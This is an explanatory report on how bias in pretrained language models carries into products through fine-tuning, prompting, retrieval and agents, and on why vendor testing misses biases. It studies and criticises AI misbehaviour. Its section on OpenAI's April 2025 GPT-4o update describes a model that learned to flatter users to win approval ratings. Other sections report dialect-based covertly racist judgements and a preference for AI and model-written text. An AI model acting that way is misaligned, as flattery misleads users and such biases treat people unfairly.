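They measured RoBERTa's intrinsic bias separately, by how strongly it linked "he" or "she" with each occupation and how negative its suggested words were in sentences about each group. They then altered the model before fine-tuning. In some runs they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, which erased what the model had learned. In others they added noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They also tried SentDebias, which finds the direction in the embeddings associated with a bias and subtracts it.

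If the hypothesis were right, these changes should have altered the downstream bias, but mostly they didn't. After the random changes, the disparities between occupations still correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. SentDebias weakened the link between pronouns and jobs as intended, yet surgeons with "he" biographies kept their 1.3-fold advantage. The comment task was a partial exception. Its correlation was lower, at 0.64, and without pretraining the typical bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not.

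The fine-tuning data explained much more than the model's own bias did. In a regression that included both sources, a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio above. Cutting the model's own pronoun gap by 0.3 on a log scale, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. In the comment task, the model's own bias explained more, but still less than the data.

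This seems to imply that customers should fix their data, so Steed and colleagues tested that too. They removed biographies until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he", but the disparities hardly changed. They also removed every comment that mentioned a particular group. The pretrained model's biases still correlated at 0.93 with the original ones, and it labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The old pattern disappeared only when they removed both the comments and the pretraining, which lowered the correlation to 0.09.

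In the comment task, the bias came from both the web text used in pretraining and the comments used to adapt the model. Either source was enough to sustain it, so removing only one looked useless. The paper's title is fair, but a customer would be wrong to conclude from it that the vendor's model doesn't matter.

Rebalancing may also have been too crude a repair, because a customer's data can indicate gender through many words besides pronouns. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) of the bank Wells Fargo repeated much of the work with BERT, a similar model. Rebalancing failed again, but the pretrained model's bias fell in every occupation when they searched the embeddings for words close to "he" and "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies.

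### A correction that carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) got a more encouraging result from the same model in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on the names of groups, such as "Muslim". They then discarded the part that made the final decision and fine-tuned the rest on a different hate-speech dataset, without trying to reduce bias further. This imitates a vendor who corrects a model and a customer who then trains it without thinking about bias.

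One test used 25,000 harmless sentences from the *New York Times*, each mentioning a group. When the customer's dataset came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, a model without the first stage correctly classified 73% of the sentences as harmless. An uncorrected model that went through both stages got 77% right, and the corrected model got 81%. Correcting the bias directly in the customer's stage gave 84%. Results varied a lot between runs, so the small differences mean little, but the corrected model also did better in several other tests.

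The benefit was less reliable when the tasks differed. Jin and colleagues corrected a model for gender bias while training it to predict occupations, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The final model was less biased than one that went through the same two stages without correction, but more biased than one that skipped the occupation training. Attempts to correct several biases in one model also gave mixed results.

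The two papers probably disagree less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues trained the whole model to behave differently, for example to rely less on group names, and then trained it on a similar task where that behavior was useful. They also found that the early steps of the customer's training had little tendency to restore its reliance on those names. SentDebias only adjusts how the model represents words, and a model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of biographies can relearn the associations from them.

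### What prompting does to the pattern and the size

Most customers today adapt a model by writing prompts, and the models they use are far larger than RoBERTa and predict the next word instead of a hidden one. Researchers at Apple studied this case in two papers. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's gender biases before and after prompting were closely correlated, even when the model was prompted to be fair or to be biased. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to other demographic groups and more kinds of prompt.

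The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, as well as Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The main test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, such as "The mechanic greeted the receptionist because she was in a good mood", the pronoun could refer to either person, while in the other half only one reading is possible. To measure intrinsic bias, they looked at which occupation the model favoured as a continuation of the text. To measure bias after prompting, they put the same sentence in a multiple-choice question, with "unknown" as a third option.

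They used one metric for both measurements, which earlier studies had not done. For each occupation $j$, it is the difference between how often the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female:

$$b_j = P(\text{picks } j \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{picks } j \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

The average of $|b_j|$ over the 40 occupations gives the size of the bias. The correlation between the intrinsic and the prompted values of $b_j$ shows whether the pattern stays the same. For gender, this correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models, both with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with three (few-shot). It stayed at or above 0.90 in Llama 3 8B when the researchers varied the number of examples from 20 to 100 and chose examples that went against the stereotype.

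The correlation can be high even when the bias shrinks. Suppose a model's values for mechanics, cooks and nurses are +40, +10 and −30 points, and a prompt halves them to +20, +5 and −15. The correlation is exactly 1, although half of the bias has gone. Something similar happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a zero-shot prompt. Llama 3 8B's fell from 36.9% to 27.8%, and Falcon's only from 29.5% to 28.2%.

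The average for Llama 3 8B also combines two different results. The bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3% on sentences with only one possible reading, but rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%, on ambiguous sentences. The prompt seems to have helped this model mainly where the text contained the answer. That is a problem for the résumé screener, because whether a candidate would make a good receptionist is usually a matter of judgement.

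The pattern was also weaker for some groups. On BBQ, the test with questions about two people from different groups, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but the lower bounds were 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. So a customer can't assume that a nationality bias found in the model will show up in the same form in the product.

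### Why the studies disagree

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which contained biases of their own. The Apple team studied prompting, which adds a few examples at most, so the product gets most of its associations from the model. The vendor's model therefore probably matters more when a customer adapts it by prompting.

Whether a study finds that bias transfers also depends on its metrics. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared six measures of bias on 19 models and found no transfer. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute this result to mismatched metrics and noisy datasets. For stereotypes, the paper measured bias in the original model from the probabilities of paired sentences, and in the adapted model from a classifier's ratings of the text that model wrote.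 Two such measures could disagree even if the bias carried over perfectly.

Using one metric on one set of sentences solves this problem but makes the two tests very similar. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared standard bias tests with tests based on realistic uses, and found that a model's biases in different realistic uses were largely uncorrelated. So a customer can learn little about how a model will score résumés from a correlation of 0.94 between two ways of asking it about pronouns.

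The researchers also asked different questions. Steed and colleagues found that intrinsic and downstream bias were correlated in the unaltered model, at 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments. They rejected the strong form of the hypothesis because changing the model had little effect on downstream bias. Sivakumar and colleagues measured a much stronger correlation, but did not test whether changing the model's intrinsic bias would change its bias when prompted.

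### Is the model's bias the cause?

Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no claim about cause. They ran the same weights twice on the same sentences, so some correlation was almost inevitable. Yet they recommend fairer pretrained models as the most direct way to prevent bias transfer, which works only if reducing the model's bias also reduces the product's.

Their own figures give some reason for doubt. The instruction-tuned versions of Falcon and Mistral both had less intrinsic bias than the untuned versions, but more bias when prompted. Falcon's intrinsic bias was 29.5% with tuning and 30.9% without, while its bias under a zero-shot prompt was 28.2% with tuning and 23.8% without. Mistral's prompted bias was higher after tuning in the few-shot test. This isn't a clean test, because both tuned models also answered these prompts more accurately, and a model that answers erratically can look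 less biased than it is. However, a preliminary experiment that adjusted the most biased attention heads, small components that relate words to one another, partly reduced the bias.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, ran a better test of cause, though with fine-tuning instead of prompts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini on questions such as who often has trouble paying back a loan. The training pushed the probabilities of "women" and "men" towards each other, with penalties for the remaining gap and for drifting from the original model on neutral text. The average gap between the stereotyped answer and its opposite fell by 85% to 93%.

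The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune corrected and uncorrected versions of three models on three datasets about income, employment and credit. They compared the versions on three measures of fairness between men and women. The corrected version was fairer in 23 of the 27 comparisons, and accuracy did not change significantly.

This is evidence of cause, but most of the improvements were small. On the income data, the gap between the shares of men and women the model predicted to be high earners shrank by 2% to 3% of its original size. A measure of differences in error rates improved by 7% to 11%. On the small credit dataset, two of Llama's three disparities roughly doubled. Removing nearly all of the measured stereotype from the model therefore removed only a little of the product's unfairness. The rest probably came largely from the datasets, which also have gender disparities. Steed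 and colleagues found something similar.

One result also resembles their finding that bias has two sources. Arzaghi and colleagues fed the models' internal representations of people into a simple classifier, without fine-tuning the models. On the employment data, Llama's gap between men and women was 0.084. Correcting only the model reduced the gap to 0.071, and only adding copies of the training records with the gender switched reduced it to 0.080. Doing both reduced it to 0.014, and results for the other two models were much the same. The combined effect didn't appear on the other datasets or when the researchers fine-tuned the models, so this result is too limited to base a policy on. But it suggests that a vendor's correction can appear to have little effect until the customer corrects the training data too.

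None of these studies tests the case that matters most to the résumé screener, in which a vendor reduces one bias in a large model and a customer then prompts that model. With a closed model, only the vendor can make that change.

### How fine-tuning can undo a vendor's work

Adaptation may also undo a vendor's corrections. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models with seven to eight billion parameters on popular, cleaned-up collections of conversations. The data was not meant to make the models less fair. They used four methods that train only a small number of parameters, and tested 235 of the resulting models on a short version of BBQ.

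The models became less fair overall after fine-tuning. A quarter of them lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy on questions that didn't give enough information to choose a person. A quarter of those built on Llama lost at least 30 points, while those built on Qwen hardly changed on average. Another 96 models, trained on programming exercises, also became less fair, so a customer who fine-tunes a model to write code can change how it treats nationality or religion.

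The categories in which the original models were fairest tended to lose the most accuracy, with the largest drops for sexual orientation and nationality. Fine-tuning would produce this pattern if it weakened the vendor's mitigation. But high scores also have more room to drop, and Mistral, whose documentation describes no safety training, lost accuracy too. Some of the loss may therefore come from the models answering less carefully in general.

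The choice of method made a clear difference. LoRA and IA³, which rescales some of the model's internal signals, did the least harm. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning did the most. Both train strings of numbers, not written instructions, that the software feeds to the model with each request. Most customers probably use one of the less harmful methods, since LoRA accounted for about 48,000 of the nearly 50,000 models of this sort that the researchers found on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

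Fine-tuning can also create a bias that neither the vendor nor the customer would find by reading the data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small Llama and Qwen models on about 1,000 questions and answers in which choosing by sex is acceptable, such as selecting animals for breeding. They then asked the models about equality between men and women at work and elsewhere. The share of answers that another model rated unacceptable was 0.6% to 3.4% before the training and 29% to 51% after it.

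The researchers traced the effect to the models' internal representations. Questions about breeding and questions about hiring can have a similar structure, so the models represented them similarly, and training that shifted one also shifted the other. The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training examples, so the figures are higher than a customer would normally see. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

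This bias did not exist until the customer trained the model, so no test by the vendor could have found it. The customer could easily miss it too, because the models trained on animal breeding gave bad answers less than 2% of the time on a general test of harmful behaviour. In the privacy experiment, mixing in examples from the affected area reliably helped, but mixing in general safety examples did not.

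Customers can also use fine-tuning to reduce bias. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025), fine-tuning against bias raised Llama 3.1 8B's bias-resistance score from 54.7% to 88.9%. But correcting one bias can have side effects. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training three models against gender bias made them fairer on average but significantly less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

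### Products that look things up or act

Many products search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The screener, for example, might look up the hotel chain's notes on past hires. Studies conflict on how retrieval affects bias. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) controlled how stereotyped the documents were, in English, Japanese and Chinese, and found that models often amplified the documents' biases, even if the models had little bias themselves. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) tested various document collections and more than 13 types of bias, and found that retrieval reduced bias overall.

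Both can be right if the result depends on the documents. A model may rely less on stereotypes when it retrieves ordinary text about a subject, and more when that text is itself stereotyped. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that the effect of retrieval on fairness also depended on the size of the model, and proposed remedies for small ones. A fair model may therefore still give unfair answers in a product with retrieval, where the customer or the deployer usually chooses the documents.

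A model can give fair answers to questions and still act unfairly as an agent. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 12 combinations of a scenario and a social attribute. GPT-4o showed significant bias in one combination when asked directly, but in 11 when it simulated people with assigned identities and decided what they would do. The average gap between groups rose from 0.083 to 0.549. Alexander, Li and Licamele (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, have since collected 506 everyday decisions in which such agents showed significant bias. The collection shows how widely the problem can occur, but not how often, because it includes only decisions that showed bias.

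A customer who gives its assistant a name and a background to make it friendlier may also make it perform worse. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that assigning agents demographic identities irrelevant to the task lowered their performance by up to 26.2%.

These findings apply less directly to a screener, which judges people but isn't assigned an identity itself. They also don't show how closely an agent's biases follow those of the underlying model. *AgentFairBench* (2026) is closer to the screener's case, since it gives a model a person's profile and compares a direct decision with one made after step-by-step reasoning, a simulated panel discussion or a chance to request more information. But each of these methods uses a single call to the model and runs no tools. Real agents search, read and act over many steps, and a small bias could grow or fade at each step.

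| Adaptation | What happens to the model's bias | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt, with or without examples | The pattern mostly remains, at least for gender; the size often falls | Strong correlations in four models (Sivakumar and colleagues), but no clean test of cause |
| Fine-tuning of a small, older model on a large dataset | The customer's data explains most of the downstream bias, but pretraining can sustain it if the customer cleans the data | Direct experiments on RoBERTa (Steed and colleagues) and BERT (Baksi and colleagues); a correction carried over between similar tasks (Jin and colleagues) |
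| LoRA fine-tuning for a decision task | Reducing the model's gender bias first usually helps, often only slightly | Direct experiments on three models of up to 8 billion weights (Arzaghi and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning on harmless conversations, code or specialist advice | The vendor's mitigation can weaken, and new biases can appear | Many small open models (Taraghi and colleagues; Bakman and colleagues) |
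| Retrieval | Depends on the documents and probably on the model's size | Conflicting results (Zhang and colleagues; Parihar and Cheng) |
| Agents | Biases that direct questions miss can appear in actions | Mostly simulations with assigned identities (Alexander and colleagues); transfer from the model not measured |

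## Why do tests before release miss biases?

A vendor can't test every combination of group, task, language and wording, so most go unchecked. The standard tests also look for biases that researchers already know about. Users seldom notice the biases these tests miss, because each user sees only their own answer, not the one somebody else would have got. People at the vendor who suspect a problem may still release the model because it did well on the tests.

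### How many outputs a test needs

Suppose a vendor wants to know whether the model behind the hotel chain's screener shortlists 50% of applicants from one group but only 48% of equally qualified applicants from another. Chance differences would hide so small a gap in a small test, as they would among the chain's 400 applicants. The number of outputs the vendor needs from each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

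where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The figure 1.96 gives a fair model a 5% chance of looking biased (5% significance), and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a real gap of this size (80% power). The answer is about 9,800 outputs per group, or 19,600 for one comparison.

A general-purpose model needs many such comparisons. Ten pairs of groups, 20 tasks, 10 languages and 5 styles of prompt make 10,000 comparisons, which would take about 196 million outputs. Looking for one-point gaps would take four times as many. The results would also be hard to interpret. If 100 of the 10,000 comparisons had a real two-point gap, the vendor could expect to find 80 of them and get about 495 false alarms from the other 9,900. To remove nearly all the false alarms and still find 80 of the real gaps, the vendor would need a stricter threshold and almost four times as many outputs.

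Counterfactual pairs make this much cheaper. If the vendor runs the same résumé under two names, differences between résumés no longer blur the result, and only the cases where the decision changes matter. Suppose 4% of résumés pass only with the first name and 2% pass only with the second. The gap is still two points, but the vendor now needs only

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.06}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}180 \text{ pairs}$$

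Using pairs reduces the whole programme to about 24 million outputs. The size of this reduction depends on how consistent the model is. If its decision changed on half of the résumés, in both directions, using pairs would not reduce the number of outputs needed.

The audit by Elbouanani and colleagues used pairs of this kind and still needed 1.9 billion data points. The researchers inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries into about 1,000 sentences per task, and repeated this in three languages with four styles of prompt. This produced nearly 120 million data points per model across twelve tasks and three kinds of name.

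A large vendor could probably afford this for one model, but it would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT.

### What a good score on BBQ leaves open

Vendors therefore rely on a limited set of tests. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (2021), which covers nine characteristics, including age, disability, nationality and religion. A question in its style might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who both rang a helpdesk, and ask which of them couldn't use the computer. The ambiguous version stops there, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer, for example that the 25-year-old had never used a computer before. The ambiguous version shows whether a model relies on a stereotype when information is missing,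 and the other shows whether it follows the text when the text contradicts the stereotype.

Recent models make few mistakes on the ambiguous questions. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 got 98% of them right, and the newer models that Ramineni and colleagues tested did about as well or better. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores, from 83% to 91%, for three models from 2024, though these models often refused to answer and hardly ever gave the stereotyped answer. Vendors still use the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on it, next to tests of political even-handedness and election integrity.

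A benchmark on which most models score close to 100% is saturated, so it can no longer show which of two models is less biased. BBQ's questions have also been public for five years, so some models may have seen them in training. A bigger problem for the hotel chain is that BBQ's ambiguous questions always offer a safe answer, which is that there isn't enough information to tell. A screener that has to rank 400 applicants doesn't have that option. BBQ also identifies the groups in the text, which gives a model a cue to be careful.

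A model with a good score may also have biases outside the nine categories. The three models that Huang and colleagues tested chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance. When the researchers asked them to compare two items, the order determined the choice in 30% to 66% of cases. A résumé screener built on such a model might treat men and women equally but still favour whichever résumé it reads first.

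### Prejudice against a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by their use of African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, when the prompts never mention race. The researchers adapted the matched-guise method from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. Instead of recordings, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, one tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of words like "intelligent" and "lazy". A second experiment used unrelated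 tweets in the two dialects, which is less controlled but closer to real use.

Researchers tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The words that the older models linked most strongly with African American English included "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant", which were among the most common stereotypes of African Americans in surveys of white Americans in the 1930s. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

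Courts don't decide cases based on a tweet, so these percentages don't predict the size of the bias in a real product. The direction of the bias is more reliable, because the researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results. A résumé screener may be less affected than a product that reads chats or social media posts, since most people write applications in standard English.

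When Hofmann and colleagues asked the same models directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive words, such as "brilliant". The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive), the words about African Americans averaged 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The words about speakers of African American English averaged −1.15 and −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones, but more prejudice against the dialect. A vendor that tested only by naming groups would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

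Hofmann and colleagues suggest that vendors had removed the racism they knew about. Filters and human raters catch open insults, but common feedback datasets contained no examples teaching models to treat African American English and standard English equally, and evaluators seldom tested whether they did. Post-training may even make the bias worse. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), reward models often prefer standard English and are about 4% less accurate on text in African American English.

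### The same bias in later models

The prejudice persists in some later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave standard English higher scores for intelligence, politeness and other good traits. Many of the differences were small, but the gap in how articulate the writer seemed was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in all three models.

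The gaps generally grew when the models received both versions at once. DeepSeek-V3's increased by about half on average, although some versions of Llama didn't show the same growth. A product that ranks applicants may compare them with one another, so a vendor that tests it by scoring one text at a time could find a smaller bias than the product has in use.

Stating the dialect in the prompt also increased the gap in side-by-side comparisons for two of the models. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that models respond more favorably when the prompt mentions race, because the labels differ. A model may have learned to speak well of African Americans as a group and still mark down a tweet labeled as African American English.

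*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a different kind of test, which measures what a model is likely to write next. Each of six open models got the beginning of a tweet and two possible endings, one in African American English and one in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across 17,479 tweets, all six preferred the standard English endings, and grammatical constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. When the models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the two dialect versions of a tweet received different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs.

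Part of that change may come from the translations, which a Google model wrote. To separate the two effects, the researchers had the model translate each tweet back into the dialect, then calculated a second score using only cases where the original and the back-translation got the same label. For Google's Gemma 3, agreement between the dialects rose only from 85% to 87%. Test pairs that differ by name are easy to build, but pairs that differ by dialect are much harder, which may be one reason fewer vendors test for dialect bias.

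These results are compatible with the 2026 hiring audit, in which later models showed either no racial gap or one in favour of Black applicants, because the audit changed names while these studies changed grammar. A vendor could pass a test that changes names and still fail one that changes grammar.

### Models that pass explicit tests and fail implicit ones

In a 2025 journal article, Bai and colleagues found a similar split without using dialect. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. Speed means little for a language model, so they asked the model to sort a list of words between two labels. For example, it had to write either "boy" or "girl" next to each school subject.

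Their score adds the stereotyped share of the words given to each label and subtracts 1, so that an even split scores 0 and a fully stereotyped one scores 1. In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. That gives

$$\frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 \approx 0.43$$

When the labels were "black" and "white", the model gave all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive ones to "white", for a score of 1. Across eight models, including two versions of Claude 3, the researchers found a bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

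There are good reasons to be cautious about these scores. The task forces a choice, so a model with a slight bias could sort every word the same way and appear extremely biased. The word "black" also has negative associations unrelated to race, such as mourning and bad weather, and the bias was weaker when the researchers used African names instead. They found no bias for Asian or Hispanic names.

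A second test partly answers these doubts. The researchers asked the models to make small decisions in which either choice would look reasonable. In one, GPT-4, which had scored 98% on the ambiguous BBQ questions, wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate. It then tended to recommend that the white candidate apply to be an executive and the Black candidate a secretary. In this test too, models made biased decisions on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the effects were weaker, and the word-sorting scores helped to predict the decisions.

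Implicit tests still depend on somebody choosing what to pair. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* uses the same method to test whether models associate words like "reliable" with Western or traditional Chinese medicine. That pair wasn't among the original 21, so a vendor that ran only those wouldn't have learned whether its model had this bias.

### A preference for AI

Some biases concern things that fairness tests don't treat as groups. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) examines whether models favour artificial intelligence. The study first appeared in January 2026 and has since added newer models. The current version covers eleven, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

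The researchers began by asking the models open questions, such as which five things are best to study or invest in. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often it ought to appear, so this can't establish a bias, but it gave them something to test. They then asked the models to estimate salaries for jobs in American government records. In 495 pairs of closely matched jobs, one with an AI-related title and one without, they swapped the titles and left the occupation, place, industry and year unchanged. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, while the recorded pay for the AI jobs was only 2.7% higher.

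The swap is good evidence that the title causes the higher estimate, but it is less certain that the estimate is wrong. The records give the prevailing wage, which is a standard rate for an occupation in an area, and employers may pay AI specialists well above it. The third experiment avoids this problem by using counts of degrees and other qualifications. Relative to the true numbers, the models overestimated the output of AI programmes by 28% more than that of similar computing programmes. In both experiments, all eleven models gave relatively higher estimates for AI.

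A customer who used such a model to set salaries could overpay one employee and underpay the next because of a job title, and an audit by race and sex might find nothing wrong. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed a related preference. Models choose products and other items with model-written descriptions more often than people do. Xu and colleagues measured a similar preference for model-written résumés.

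### Why one answer reveals so little

Users can also miss the biases that a vendor's tests miss. Together they see far more outputs than any tester, but each user sees only their own. When GPT-4 recommends a Black candidate for a secretarial job, nothing in the answer looks wrong, and the candidate may suit the job. The bias lies in what the model would have recommended if the candidates' names had been swapped, which the user doesn't see.

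Even a suspicious user learns little from a few answers. Suppose the user thinks a model is equally likely to be fair or biased, where a fair model chooses the stereotyped option half the time and a biased one chooses it 60% of the time. One stereotyped answer should raise the user's estimate that the model is biased from 50% to about 55%. After 20 answers, 12 of them stereotyped, the estimate should be only about 60%.

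Numerical scores are no easier to judge. An applicant who gets 71 instead of 74 cannot tell that three points are missing, and a recruiter can usually find something in the résumé to justify either number. Equal scores can also hide a difference. Kondapally and colleagues found that Llama sometimes gave versions of a tweet in two dialects much the same score for intelligence but assigned different probabilities to that score. A product that used those probabilities to break ties could favour one dialect even though the visible scores matched.

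The same limits apply when a vendor's staff try out a new model by talking to it. They can notice a strange tone, but they won't notice a two-point gap between groups.

### How OpenAI came to release a flattering model

Sometimes a vendor's staff notice signs of a problem, and the company releases the model anyway. The best-documented case is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which OpenAI described in detail a week later.

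The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI came to believe that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal an effect that comes from combining them, and testing every combination would take too many tests.

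OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the finished model. The model generally did well on automated tests of things like mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users, and OpenAI also examined how the model handled subjects such as suicide. Users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talked with the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

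The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the measures OpenAI used to judge it. A model that has learned to please raters will tend to get good ratings even if its answers are no better. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made any of that research part of its release process. It later said it had made "the wrong call" in trusting the favourable numbers over its testers' unease.

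The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

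OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect measurements or human judgement. That rule is sensible but difficult to apply, because testers probably have doubts about many models that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every doubt might release very little. OpenAI gave no figures on how often its testers' doubts had been justified.

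Sycophancy was also unusually easy to discover after release. Anyone who shares a bad idea with a chatbot and gets lavish praise can see the problem in a single conversation, yet OpenAI still needed a weekend of use on that scale to be sure. A small penalty for a foreign degree would be much harder to see, so users would be unlikely to complain about it.

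## How long does outside research take to reach a new model?

A study of a new model typically appears more than a year after the model's release. By then the vendor has usually released a newer model and may have changed or withdrawn the old one. Some findings still hold for newer models, but in other cases the bias has shrunk, reversed or taken a different form.

### Measuring the delay

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models with one another or with some other standard. For each publication, Gabashvili counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the paper's first appearance online. The median was 474 days, or about 15 and a half months. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because many of the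 models were new at the time.

The same delay matters more when vendors release models faster. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release, up from 69% in 2023. A customer who moves to the new model will usually find that the published studies cover the old one. Those studies still apply to the older model, which many customers keep using.

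Slow journals explain only part of the delay. About a third of the journal articles had usable submission dates. In these, the model's median age at submission was 299 days, and publication took a median of 137 more days. Of the articles published after a successor model's release, 80.6% had also been submitted after it. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, had a median lag of 218 days, compared with 504.5 days for journal articles.

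Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found a similar delay in medicine. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, and could calculate a lag for about half of them. The average lag rose from four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to 18 months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026. This estimate is cautious because they assumed that a paper naming only "GPT-4" had tested the latest version available at the time.

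Some of that increase was inevitable, since a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. They moved to newer models, but this offset only about 56% of the aging.

Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies in the collection, tested models with a median age of 21 months, compared with three months for preprints. The choice of model seems to matter more to this gap than the time a trial takes. Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested one from a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other research, although only 22 trials fell into this group.

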